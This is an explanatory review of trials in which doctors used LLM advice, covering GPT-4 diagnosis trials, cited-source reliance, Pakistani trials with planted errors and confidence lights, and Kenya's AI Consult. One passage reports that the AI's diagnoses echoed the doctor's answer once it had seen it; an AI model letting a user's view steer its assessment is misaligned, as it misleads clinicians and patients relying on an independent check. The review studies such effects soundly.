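The New York Times report also describes doctors who kept their own diagnosis when the chatbot disagreed. If doctors often ignored excellent answers from GPT-4, that could explain why pasting in the case made no difference. The scores from the diagnosis trial can't show whether this was common, because the doctors didn't record an answer before consulting GPT-4.

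Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) did record doctors' first answers in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*. They showed 50 doctors a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain and asked four multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the doctors saw advice from GPT-4 or questioned it themselves, and could then change their answer. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% in the half who saw a white male actor, and from 63% to 80% in the half who saw a Black female actor.

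Doctors are therefore willing to change their answers, at least on this case. Much of the improvement came from the first question, where only 12% initially chose to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. But every doctor got the AI's advice, so some might have improved just by thinking again. The experiment also mainly measured whether doctors accept good advice. When the researchers put the same case to ChatGPT in May 2024, it sometimes recommended an urgent stress test within two or three days instead of the emergency department. A doctor who readily accepts GPT-4's advice would have done worse on those occasions.

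There is not enough evidence that any one of the three explanations accounts for the diagnosis trial's results by itself. The marking may also have contributed, because fuller written answers earned more marks, as they did in the management cases.

### Software that compares two opinions

If doctors need better prompts and a reason to consider disagreement, software can provide both. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 a long set of standing instructions and tested it with 70 doctors between December 2024 and January 2025. They reused the six cases and marking scheme from the diagnosis trial.

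The software worked in one of two ways. In the AI-second group, 43 doctors wrote their own answers, then pasted them into the software with the case. The software gave its own assessment, followed by a table showing where the two assessments agreed and differed and a short critique of each diagnosis. The doctors then kept or revised their answers. In the AI-first group, 27 doctors pasted in the case and read the AI's assessment before writing their own, and could then ask for the same comparison.

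Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, against 75% with conventional resources. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance. The AI alone scored between 87% and 90%, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses, and neither group of doctors who used it scored significantly differently. The AI's main effect was to make very poor scores much rarer.

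The 75% comes from the first answers of the AI-second group, because the trial had no separate group of doctors working without AI. The rise from 75% to 82% is therefore a before-and-after comparison, and some of it may have come from giving doctors a second look at the case. The AI-first result is less open to that objection because it comes from comparing two randomly assigned groups of doctors.

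Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the 2024 trial to the design of their software. The scores of the AI alone and of doctors without it had barely changed. But the doctors in the later trial were also more familiar with AI, with 39% using it at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier trial. A facilitator also began each session by showing everyone how to paste in a case and reminding them that the system could be wrong. Because of this brief training, the trial can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of instruction.

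The AI also made some answers worse. In the AI-second group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, usually by a single point. A lost point might mean a missed test or a wrong diagnosis for a real patient, so an average improvement of 7 points doesn't show that the system is safe.

The doctor's answer also influenced the AI's diagnoses, which is the content steering that Lopez and colleagues described. When the AI went second, its instructions were to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answer, but that answer was already in the conversation. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in matched cases where the AI had not seen the doctor's answer.

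### How doctors responded to cited sources

Cited sources can also help doctors judge an AI's answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) reports a study of CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites the passages it used for its answer. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, a model that hospitals can install on their own computers.

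Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer with its cited passages, judged whether each passage supported it, and decided whether to change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The doctors recorded their first answers, which let Chanda and colleagues measure relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). In 171 decisions, the doctors were initially wrong and CORA was right, and they switched to the right answer in 110 (RAIR 64.3%). In another 48, they were initially right and CORA was wrong, and they kept their answer in 31 (RSR 64.6%). So they missed about a third of the chances to correct a mistake and gave up about a third of the right answers that CORA contradicted.

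Doctors accepted 76.9% of CORA's good corrections when they thought at least one cited passage supported its answer, compared with 34.0% when they saw no support. But they also accepted more of its mistakes. Their RSR, the share of correct answers they kept when CORA was wrong, was 92.0% when they saw no support and 34.8% (8 of 23 decisions) when they did.

A passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to show that an answer is correct. Suppose an AI recommends a drug for the breathless woman and cites a guideline that recommends it for heart failure. The citation is genuine and relevant, but it doesn't show that the drug is safe with her kidney disease. A doctor who checks only that the guideline mentions heart failure may trust a bad recommendation more than they would have without the citation.

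It is less clear that the citations caused the doctors to change their minds. The doctors judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, and the figures for resisting its mistakes come from only 48 decisions. Still, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes a similar trade-off with explanations that included examples. People who saw these explanations accepted more good advice than people whose explanations only pointed to features, but resisted bad advice less often than people who saw no explanation.

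### When a doctor's review improves on the AI alone

RAIR and RSR can be used to calculate when a doctor's review will raise accuracy above the AI's own. This works for decisions that are either right or wrong, such as answers to the dermatology questions, but not for partial marks like those in the GPT-4 trials.

Let *a* be the share of cases that the doctor and the AI both get right on their own, *b* the share that only the AI gets right, and *d* the share that only the doctor gets right. The AI alone is right in *a* + *b* of cases, and the doctor alone in *a* + *d*.

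Now let the doctor see the AI's answer and make the final decision. Assume that answers they both had right stay right, and that cases they both had wrong stay wrong. The doctor adopts the AI's correct answer in a share of *b* equal to RAIR, and keeps their own correct answer in a share of *d* equal to RSR:

accuracy with review = *a* + *b* × RAIR + *d* × RSR

Review beats the AI alone when this is greater than *a* + *b*. Subtracting *a* and *b* × RAIR from both sides leaves:

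*d* × RSR > *b* × (1 − RAIR)

A doctor's review improves on the AI only if the share of cases in which the doctor catches the AI's mistake is larger than the share in which the doctor rejects the AI's correct answer and stays wrong.

The following example is invented, but it uses the RAIR and RSR that Chanda and colleagues measured. Of 100 cases, the doctor and the AI are both right on 60, only the AI is right on 20, only the doctor is right on 5, and neither is right on the other 15.

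| Who is right at first | Cases | Right with doctor alone | Right with AI alone | Right after doctor's review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the AI | 20 | 0 | 20 | 12.9 |
| Only the doctor | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Neither | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 65 | 80 | about 76 |

With the AI's help, the doctor gets about 76 answers right instead of 65. The AI alone would have got 80 right. The doctor lowers that score by rejecting about seven of the AI's correct answers while catching only about three of its mistakes.

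Catching more of the AI's mistakes would not be enough to fix this, because a doctor who caught all five would still reject seven correct answers. With RSR unchanged, the doctor would have to accept about 84% of the good corrections, instead of 64%, to match the AI. The doctor could also match it by bringing more knowledge that the AI lacks. At the measured rates, the doctor would have to be right where the AI is wrong in about 11 cases instead of 5.

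A doctor who accepted every AI answer would also score 80, because RAIR would be 100% and RSR would be zero. In this example, that is more right answers than the review produced, but the doctor would add nothing. Training that only encourages trust can raise a doctor's score to the AI's but no higher.

The dermatology study's counts can be used to check the calculation. CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The doctors caught 31 of its mistakes and rejected 61 of its correct answers, so the formula predicts 614 right answers after review. The actual number was 608, because the doctors changed six answers that they and CORA had both got right. They corrected none of the 44 answers that both had got wrong. The assumption therefore made the doctors' results look better than they were, but by less than a percentage point.

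When doctors saw no passage supporting CORA's answer, they caught 23 mistakes and rejected 33 correct answers. When they did see support, they caught 8 mistakes and rejected 28 correct answers. Review lowered accuracy in both groups, but wrong rejections exceeded caught mistakes by 10 without support and by 20 with it. Hospitals might therefore make better use of doctors' time by having them review answers with poor support, but this would need to be tested.

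A doctor's RAIR and RSR may change with the specialty, the software and how obvious the AI's mistakes are. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of ways to measure reliance, notes that research on how valid such measures are across fields is still limited. The formula also counts every error equally. If the three mistakes that the doctor catches would have killed patients and the seven new errors only delay treatment for a mild rash, the doctor's review is worth having even though it lowers accuracy.

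Vignettes probably also understate *d*, the share of cases that only the doctor gets right, because the doctor and the AI read the same text. In a clinic, a doctor who asks the breathless woman about her knee could learn about the ibuprofen missing from her record and catch a mistake that a vignette would not test.

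## Trials in Pakistan of doctors trained to use AI

The doctors in the first GPT-4 trials had little or no training in using an LLM, and the disappointing diagnosis result led to a call for such training. Researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) in Pakistan have since led three randomised trials, all using vignettes, with doctors who had already taken a training course. The first measured how much the doctors gained from access to an LLM. In the second, the researchers put errors into the LLM's advice, and in the third they tested a warning meant to help doctors notice such errors.

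### What the doctors had learned

According to LUMS, doctors in the first trial completed 20 hours of structured training, which included how to recognise when the AI is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the preprint of the second trial, also describes a 20-hour course, which covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. To enter the first trial, doctors needed at least 10 hours of instruction, with hands-on practice in prompting and evaluating content, according to its registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Impact of Large Language Models on Diagnostic Reasoning*. The other two trials had the same requirement.

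For example, a doctor might practise prompting by giving the LLM the breathless woman's full history and asking which findings count against heart failure. The doctor might practise evaluation by checking whether each drug in the reply is safe with her kidney disease.

To join the trials, doctors had to be registered with the Pakistan Medical and Dental Council and to have completed the AI training course. Doctors who have completed such a course are probably more interested in AI than most of their colleagues, so the results may not apply to doctors whose hospitals require them to attend.

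### What access to GPT-4o added

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, published in *Nature Health* in February 2026, reports the first trial. Sixty licensed doctors took part between December 2024 and May 2025, and 58 finished. After the training, the researchers randomly chose which doctors could use GPT-4o alongside their normal resources. The others could not use an LLM but could use anything else, such as the research database PubMed or Google with its AI summaries turned off. Each doctor had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes. Experts graded the answers on much the same elements as in the American diagnosis trial.

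Doctors with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those without it. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case. AcademicJobs' *Cheap AI Chatbots Transform Medical Diagnoses in Low-Resource Areas* reports a larger gain of 34.3 points in the accuracy of the final diagnosis.

GPT-4o alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it (interval 5.5 to 17.5). Adding this difference to the doctors' estimated gain from using AI puts GPT-4o about 39 points ahead of the doctors without AI, so the doctors who used it closed about 70% of that gap. In the American diagnosis trial, doctors who used AI closed only 2 points of a 16-point gap.

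This contrast may not be due to the course, because the two trials differed in other ways. The American doctors scored 74% without AI, so they had much less room to improve than the Pakistani doctors, who scored 42.6%. The Pakistani doctors also used GPT-4o, a newer model than the GPT-4 the Americans used. With or without a course, a doctor with no firm diagnosis may accept a good suggestion more readily than one who already has an answer. Consistent with this, AcademicJobs reports that doctors with less than 8.5 years of experience gained most. Doctors who seldom used LLMs also gained more than frequent users, the opposite of the faint pattern in the American trial. These subgroup results are exploratory, and in a trial of 58 people they could easily be due to chance.

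LUMS reports that the doctors outperformed the AI in 31% of cases. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, the computer scientist who led the trial, said those cases involved warning signs of serious illness and details of the patient's circumstances that the AI seemed to have missed. If an LLM blamed the breathless woman's symptoms on COPD, for instance, a doctor might remember that people with heart failure often need to sleep propped up. A doctor's review is most valuable in cases like these. But GPT-4o had the higher average, so the doctors must have lost more marks in the other cases than they gained in these.

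The direction of the result matches meta-analyses cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), in which clinicians using an LLM outperformed clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varied widely, and the meta-analyses found a substantial risk that studies with poor results had gone unpublished.

### Errors planted in the advice

The second trial, later published in *NEJM AI*, ran from June to August 2025 with 44 trained doctors. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could open a GPT-4o recommendation for each one. Half the doctors received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

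In an invented example of this kind of error, an answer about the breathless woman might correctly list her swollen ankles and need for extra pillows, but then attribute everything to COPD and recommend steroid tablets, which can make the body retain more fluid. Most of the text would be true, so a doctor who skimmed it might miss the wrong conclusion.

Doctors who received error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3%. The preprint reports an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

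These averages cover all six vignettes, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each vignette that contained one. The drop was probably larger among doctors who read the bad advice, because NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

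The preprint attributes the drop to automation bias, but the lack of correct advice could also have caused it. On the three altered vignettes, the comparison group had correct advice from a strong model, while a doctor who spotted the error and ignored it would have had to manage without that help. In the first trial, working without AI lowered scores by 27.5 points, almost the same as the estimated 28-point drop in the second. The match may be a coincidence, since the two trials tested different groups of doctors. The second trial cannot show that flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice, because every doctor in it had access to AI.

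Other studies suggest that bad AI advice can make clinicians less accurate. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals who were much less accurate when given wrong AI recommendations than when working without AI.

A hospital would probably soon stop using an AI that gave bad advice in half of all cases. If one case in 20 contained an error and each error lowered the score by 28 points, the average score would fall by only 1.4 points. The real loss could be larger, because people check a system less carefully when it is usually right. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating of how suspicious the image looked. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first 10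 suggestions were all correct, which gave them a reason to trust the AI, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The drop was smaller for the most experienced readers, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

### Whether explanations protect clinicians

Before LLMs became common, regulators had suggested that AI models should explain their answers so that clinicians could spot mistakes. Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea in a 2023 *JAMA* study. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that they surveyed 572 clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023. The clinicians read nine vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure. Some saw advice from a systematically biased model, and some also saw an image-based explanation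 of the model's answer. The biased advice made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and the explanations did not eliminate this effect, according to *AI Consilium*.

An LLM's explanations are written in fluent prose, which may be more persuasive than a picture. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer. Similarly, the dermatologists who used CORA accepted more of its mistakes when they thought a cited passage supported its answer.

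Experienced doctors may be harder to mislead with words. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which doctors' accuracy held steady even when an AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale, though medical students deferred to the bad advice more often. This seems to conflict with the mammogram experiment, in which even the most experienced radiologists did much worse. One possible reason is that doctors can check the claims in a written rationale against what they know, which they can't do with a bare rating. The two studies also involved different specialties and tasks, so this explanation is only a guess.

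Software can also withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this approach with clinicians. It reduced the overall harm from automation bias, but clinicians missed more diagnoses. They may have taken a missing prediction as reassurance, as the students in the prescribing study seem to have done when no alert appeared.

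### A traffic light for AI advice

In the third trial, researchers showed all the AI's advice to both groups of doctors but added a warning for one group. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a preprint published in June, reports the results. Seventy-two trained doctors worked through six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. The group given the warning saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, followed by a percentage and a red, orange or green light for each case. This group scored 7.6 points higher, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be very small or nearly twice the estimate.

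The registry entry of the same name on ClinicalTrials.Veeva describes how the researchers planned to choose the colour. Three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) would each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software would take the mean. The light would be red if the mean was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, orange if it was at or above that accuracy but below 100%, and green only if it was 100%. One of the three models had also written the original advice.

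The ratings below are invented, and assume that ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests is 85%.

| Confidence of the three models | Mean | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 70%, 65% | 75% | Red |
| 100%, 100%, 70% | 90% | Orange |
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |

In the second row, one model reports very low confidence, perhaps because it detected a dangerous drug, but the other two ratings outweigh it, so the doctor sees the same orange light as when all three models report 90% confidence. The colour also depends on ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests. If it had scored 95%, the same three ratings would have produced a red light, even though the advice would have been no worse.

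The light is most dangerous when all three models make the same mistake. LLMs learn from much of the same text, so they may have the same gaps in knowledge, and all three are given the same description of the patient. If nobody has recorded that the breathless woman takes ibuprofen, all three might give the top score to a plan that leaves her taking it. They might also give a correct diagnosis low ratings because the disease is rare, and a red light could then lead the doctor to abandon it.

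The trial probably made the light look better at catching errors than it would be in a clinic, because the researchers created the errors by editing ChatGPT's recommendations. GPT-5.1 might easily detect edits to its reasoning, but it would be less likely to detect its own mistakes, because whatever led it to a wrong answer could also lead it to rate that answer highly.

The 7.6-point gain is also averaged over correct and flawed advice, so it doesn't show how much came from catching errors. The doctors might have read everything more carefully once the software reminded them that ChatGPT could be wrong. If so, the accuracy figure alone, which is far easier to provide, might have worked as well as the lights. A trial that gave some doctors only the figure and others only the lights would test this.

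### Why these trials do not measure the effect of training

Every doctor in the three trials had taken a course before the researchers divided them into groups. The trials therefore tested access to AI, errors in its advice and a warning, all among trained doctors. None of them compared trained doctors with untrained ones. The first trial shows the problem most clearly:

| | Without AI | With GPT-4o |
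|---|---|---|
| Trained doctors | 42.6% | 71.4% |
| Untrained doctors | Not tested | Not tested |

The course added about one percentage point if untrained doctors would have scored 70% with GPT-4o, and about 21 if they would have scored 50%. The results of *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* are compatible with either possibility, although the paper concludes that they underscore a critical need for AI education.

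The second trial also leaves it uncertain whether training protects doctors from bad advice, because it doesn't show how many points untrained doctors would have lost. Trained doctors lost 14. If untrained doctors would have lost 25, the course prevented almost half of the loss, but if they would also have lost 14, it prevented none.

To measure the effect of training, researchers could randomly choose which doctors take the course now and which take it later. Before the second group starts, both groups would work on the same cases with the same AI, which would sometimes give wrong advice. If the doctors also recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's, the researchers could calculate RAIR and RSR to learn whether the course helped doctors accept good corrections, resist bad ones, or both.

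*Enhancing pediatric asthma management in underdeveloped regions through ChatGPT training for doctors* comes closest to this design. The researchers randomly assigned Chinese doctors to five minutes of training in either using ChatGPT or searching the medical literature. Before the training, all the doctors answered questions about childhood asthma without help. Afterwards, both groups answered the same questions with a national guideline, but one group also used ChatGPT while the other searched the internet. Any difference between the groups could therefore come from the training, ChatGPT itself or both.

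Other studies of training have different limits. Qunaibi, Al-Qaaneh and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence*, tested general practitioners and internists before and after training in informed AI use. The study had no randomised comparison group, so any improvement could partly reflect practice with the test. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) compared people who received AI-literacy training with a control group, and the trained group scored higher on an AI-literacy scale (55.2 versus 51.4). However, this was not a study of doctors, and knowing more about AI does not guarantee that a doctor will notice a wrong diagnosis.

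### What a course for doctors could contain

The evidence gives little reason to spend most of a course on writing prompts. In the American trials, how much of the case doctors entered made no clear difference, and a brief demonstration may be enough to teach the basics. The second Pakistani trial suggests that doctors have more to learn about judging the AI's answers.

Doctors could practise on a mixture of good and bad advice. In a 2025 study, *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, Waldock and colleagues asked final-year students to judge GPT-3.5's answers to ten clinical scenarios, and five of the answers were wrong. The bad answers should be hard to spot. EndoAI (2026) describes a trial with 111 medical students in which the researchers wrote misleading explanations that often used accurate facts to support a false conclusion. Practising on such examples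 would teach doctors to check whether the conclusion follows from the facts as well as whether the facts are true.

The teacher should mark doctors down as strictly for rejecting good advice from the AI as for accepting bad advice. Doctors who only practise finding errors may learn to distrust all of the AI's advice. The exercise should also include some cases where the AI lacks an important fact, such as a drug bought without a prescription, so that doctors get used to asking what the record leaves out.

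If a hospital's software shows confidence ratings, doctors need to know how it calculates them. A doctor who knows that a green light means only that three models agree has a reason to keep checking. Training on these ratings could also cover how to check cited sources.

Some educators are already testing parts of such a course. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then did an exercise with an AI chatbot. Students this early in their training may also need supervision by a clinician. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* compares two studies of students using AI, one of which found benefits. In the other, accurate AI answers did not improve students' diagnoses, and misinformation weakened the doubt that would normally lead them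 to ask for help. The commentary suggests that supervision by experienced clinicians might explain the difference.

Students also need to work through some cases without AI. *Educational strategies for clinical supervision of artificial intelligence use* argues that handing rote tasks to AI can free a learner's attention for harder ones, but handing over clinical reasoning may prevent the learner from developing that skill. For example, a student could let an LLM format the breathless woman's notes, but write down the likely causes of her symptoms before asking for the LLM's list.

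## An AI error check in Kenyan primary care clinics

The GPT-4 and Pakistani trials used vignettes, so they could not show whether patients get better when clinicians have AI help. Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested AI help with real patients. Its software, AI Consult, uses an LLM to check a clinician's notes for mistakes while the patient is still in the clinic.

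Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. Kenya relies on them because doctors are scarce. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD. Clinical officers treat everything from colds to chest pain, often with no senior colleague to ask.

### How AI Consult works

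In the first version, introduced in February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had doctors review 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the tool. In 62% of them, the clinician changed nothing in response. The advice included something potentially harmful in 115 visits, and clinicians adopted it fully or partly in 67 of those. In 118 visits, the advice helped remove or reduce a risk in the clinician's original notes. Clinicians ignored a lot of useful advice and didn't reliably filter out bad advice. Follow-up reviews found no patient who had come to harm as a result.

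The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically, as *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes. The record has separate fields for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. Whenever the clinician finishes typing in one field and moves on, the software sends everything recorded so far, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o. The model also receives a summary of relevant clinical guidelines and examples of problems that deserve each alert colour. It returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

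| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees | What the clinician has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A ringing bell | Open the advice or ignore it |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up | Acknowledge the advice, then change the decision or leave it |

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, treated a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds about half of the tool's recommendations helpful and says the rest are rarely wrong.

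Penda experimented with when the check should run. At first, it ran only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Missing vital signs triggered a red alert, because a clinician can't safely choose tests or a diagnosis without them. Early versions also gave red alerts for minor gaps in the patient's history, but Penda relaxed that rule so that clinicians wouldn't start ignoring the pop-ups.

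This design keeps the clinician's first judgement independent of the AI, which comments only after the clinician has written something down. However, the software can check only what the clinician has typed.

### Fewer errors, after a slow start

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits with and without AI Consult. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI.

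In the main study period, which began on 1 March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 6.9% to 24.2%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (6.8% to 18.3%) than those without it. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that the doctors found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without AI Consult and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it. The treatment errors ranged from a wrong drug to missing advice to the patient.

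OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, selected the doctors who rated the notes, took part in the analysis and reporting, and employed several of the authors. The doctors were blinded, which offers some protection against bias. But they judged the care from notes, and clinicians with AI may have scored better partly because they wrote longer notes (about 600 characters against 490 by the end of the study). When two doctors rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair.

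The clinics also had to persuade clinicians to act on the alerts. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits that ended with at least one part of the record still showing a red alert. For clinicians without AI Consult, the software ran the same checks but hid the results, so Penda could calculate their rate too. At first, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts were doing little about them.

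Penda first fixed a delay that had made many alerts arrive too late. In March, it began a campaign to get clinicians to use the advice. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the software and coached others, and managers told each clinician their "left in red" rate and how it compared with their peers'. They also coached clinicians to type their notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient had gone to collect medicines. The "left in red" rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% among the others.

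The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, with an interval that included zero, and 12.7% in the main period. The faster software and the campaign were introduced close together, so the study can't separate their effects.

Among clinicians with AI Consult, the share of visits that started with a red alert also fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes, but they may also have been learning how to write notes that don't trigger alerts. A manager who looks only at the "left in red" rate can't tell these apart, because a clinician can clear an alert about a missing examination by doing the examination or just by typing that it was normal.

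The doctors found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the final treatment alert was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. Red alerts therefore deserved attention, but a green one was weak evidence that the treatment was right.

Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and Penda's reviewers found none in which the AI's advice had created a new risk. Two of the reports concerned deaths. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This happened early in the rollout, when alerts did not always appear, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw these. The other patient, a young adult with chest pain, saw a clinician who did not have AI Consult, and the software logged red alerts that nobody in the clinic could see.

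### The randomised trial

The 2025 study had little information about whether patients recovered, because about 60% of them did not answer the follow-up call. Researchers from Kenya and the UK therefore ran a trial that followed patients more closely. It enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, which Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the paper's authors held stock options in Penda.

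The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it. They assigned officers instead of patients because an officer who learned something from an alert would still know it with the next patient.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as failed if the patient came back with the same symptoms, unexpectedly needed hospital or emergency care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family doctors decided which events counted. When assessing this outcome, neither the assistants nor the panel knew which officers had AI.

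Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. These counts give an odds ratio of 1.08, slightly in favour of working without AI. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 0.77 (interval 0.55 to 1.08), in favour of AI.

### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

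The most likely explanation is that the two groups were distributed differently across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the comparison group, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at clinics where most patients saw an officer with AI, the AI group would have more failures even if the software helped.

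The following invented example has two clinics, and the first treats sicker patients.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 4 of 400 (1.0%) | 13 of 1,000 (1.3%) |
| Both clinics | 34 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 29 of 1,400 (2.1%) |

Patients do better with AI at each clinic, but the AI group does worse overall because most of its patients attend the clinic where failure is common. An adjusted analysis gives more weight to comparisons within each clinic. It also accounts for differences between officers, so one officer with an unusual number of failures affects the result less. The paper doesn't give the number of failures at each clinic, so we can't be certain this happened in Kenya.

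The adjusted estimate, which was the trial's primary analysis, is fairer than the raw count, but it doesn't show that AI Consult prevented treatment failures. It corresponds to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Michigan Public describes a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant. That figure comes from the adjusted odds ratio, and a reader could easily miss that the AI group had slightly more failures in the raw count.

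Agweyu and colleagues also note that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The researchers also lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the comparison group. The failure counts, 102 and 94, are small enough that a few extra failures among the missing patients would change the result a little.

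### Better notes but similar prescribing

The clearest benefit was in the notes. The family doctors rated 2,000 visits, and officers with AI Consult had higher odds of a better rating for diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74), treatment plan (1.71) and completeness (1.68), with all three intervals well above 1. The doctors didn't know whether the officer had used AI, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

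It is harder to tell how much the decisions themselves improved. Officers could copy parts of the software's suggestions into the record, so some of the better plans may have been the AI's words. The officer and the patient also had to carry out a plan for it to help.

The trial also measured some specific decisions, which showed no clear improvement. Among patients with a fever, 76% got antibiotics in the AI group and 79% in the comparison group. The groups did not clearly differ in correct antibiotic use, in the diagnosis or treatment of high blood pressure, or in the diagnosis of malnutrition in children. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed a real benefit. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 US cents per patient, while the LLM cost 4 cents per patient.

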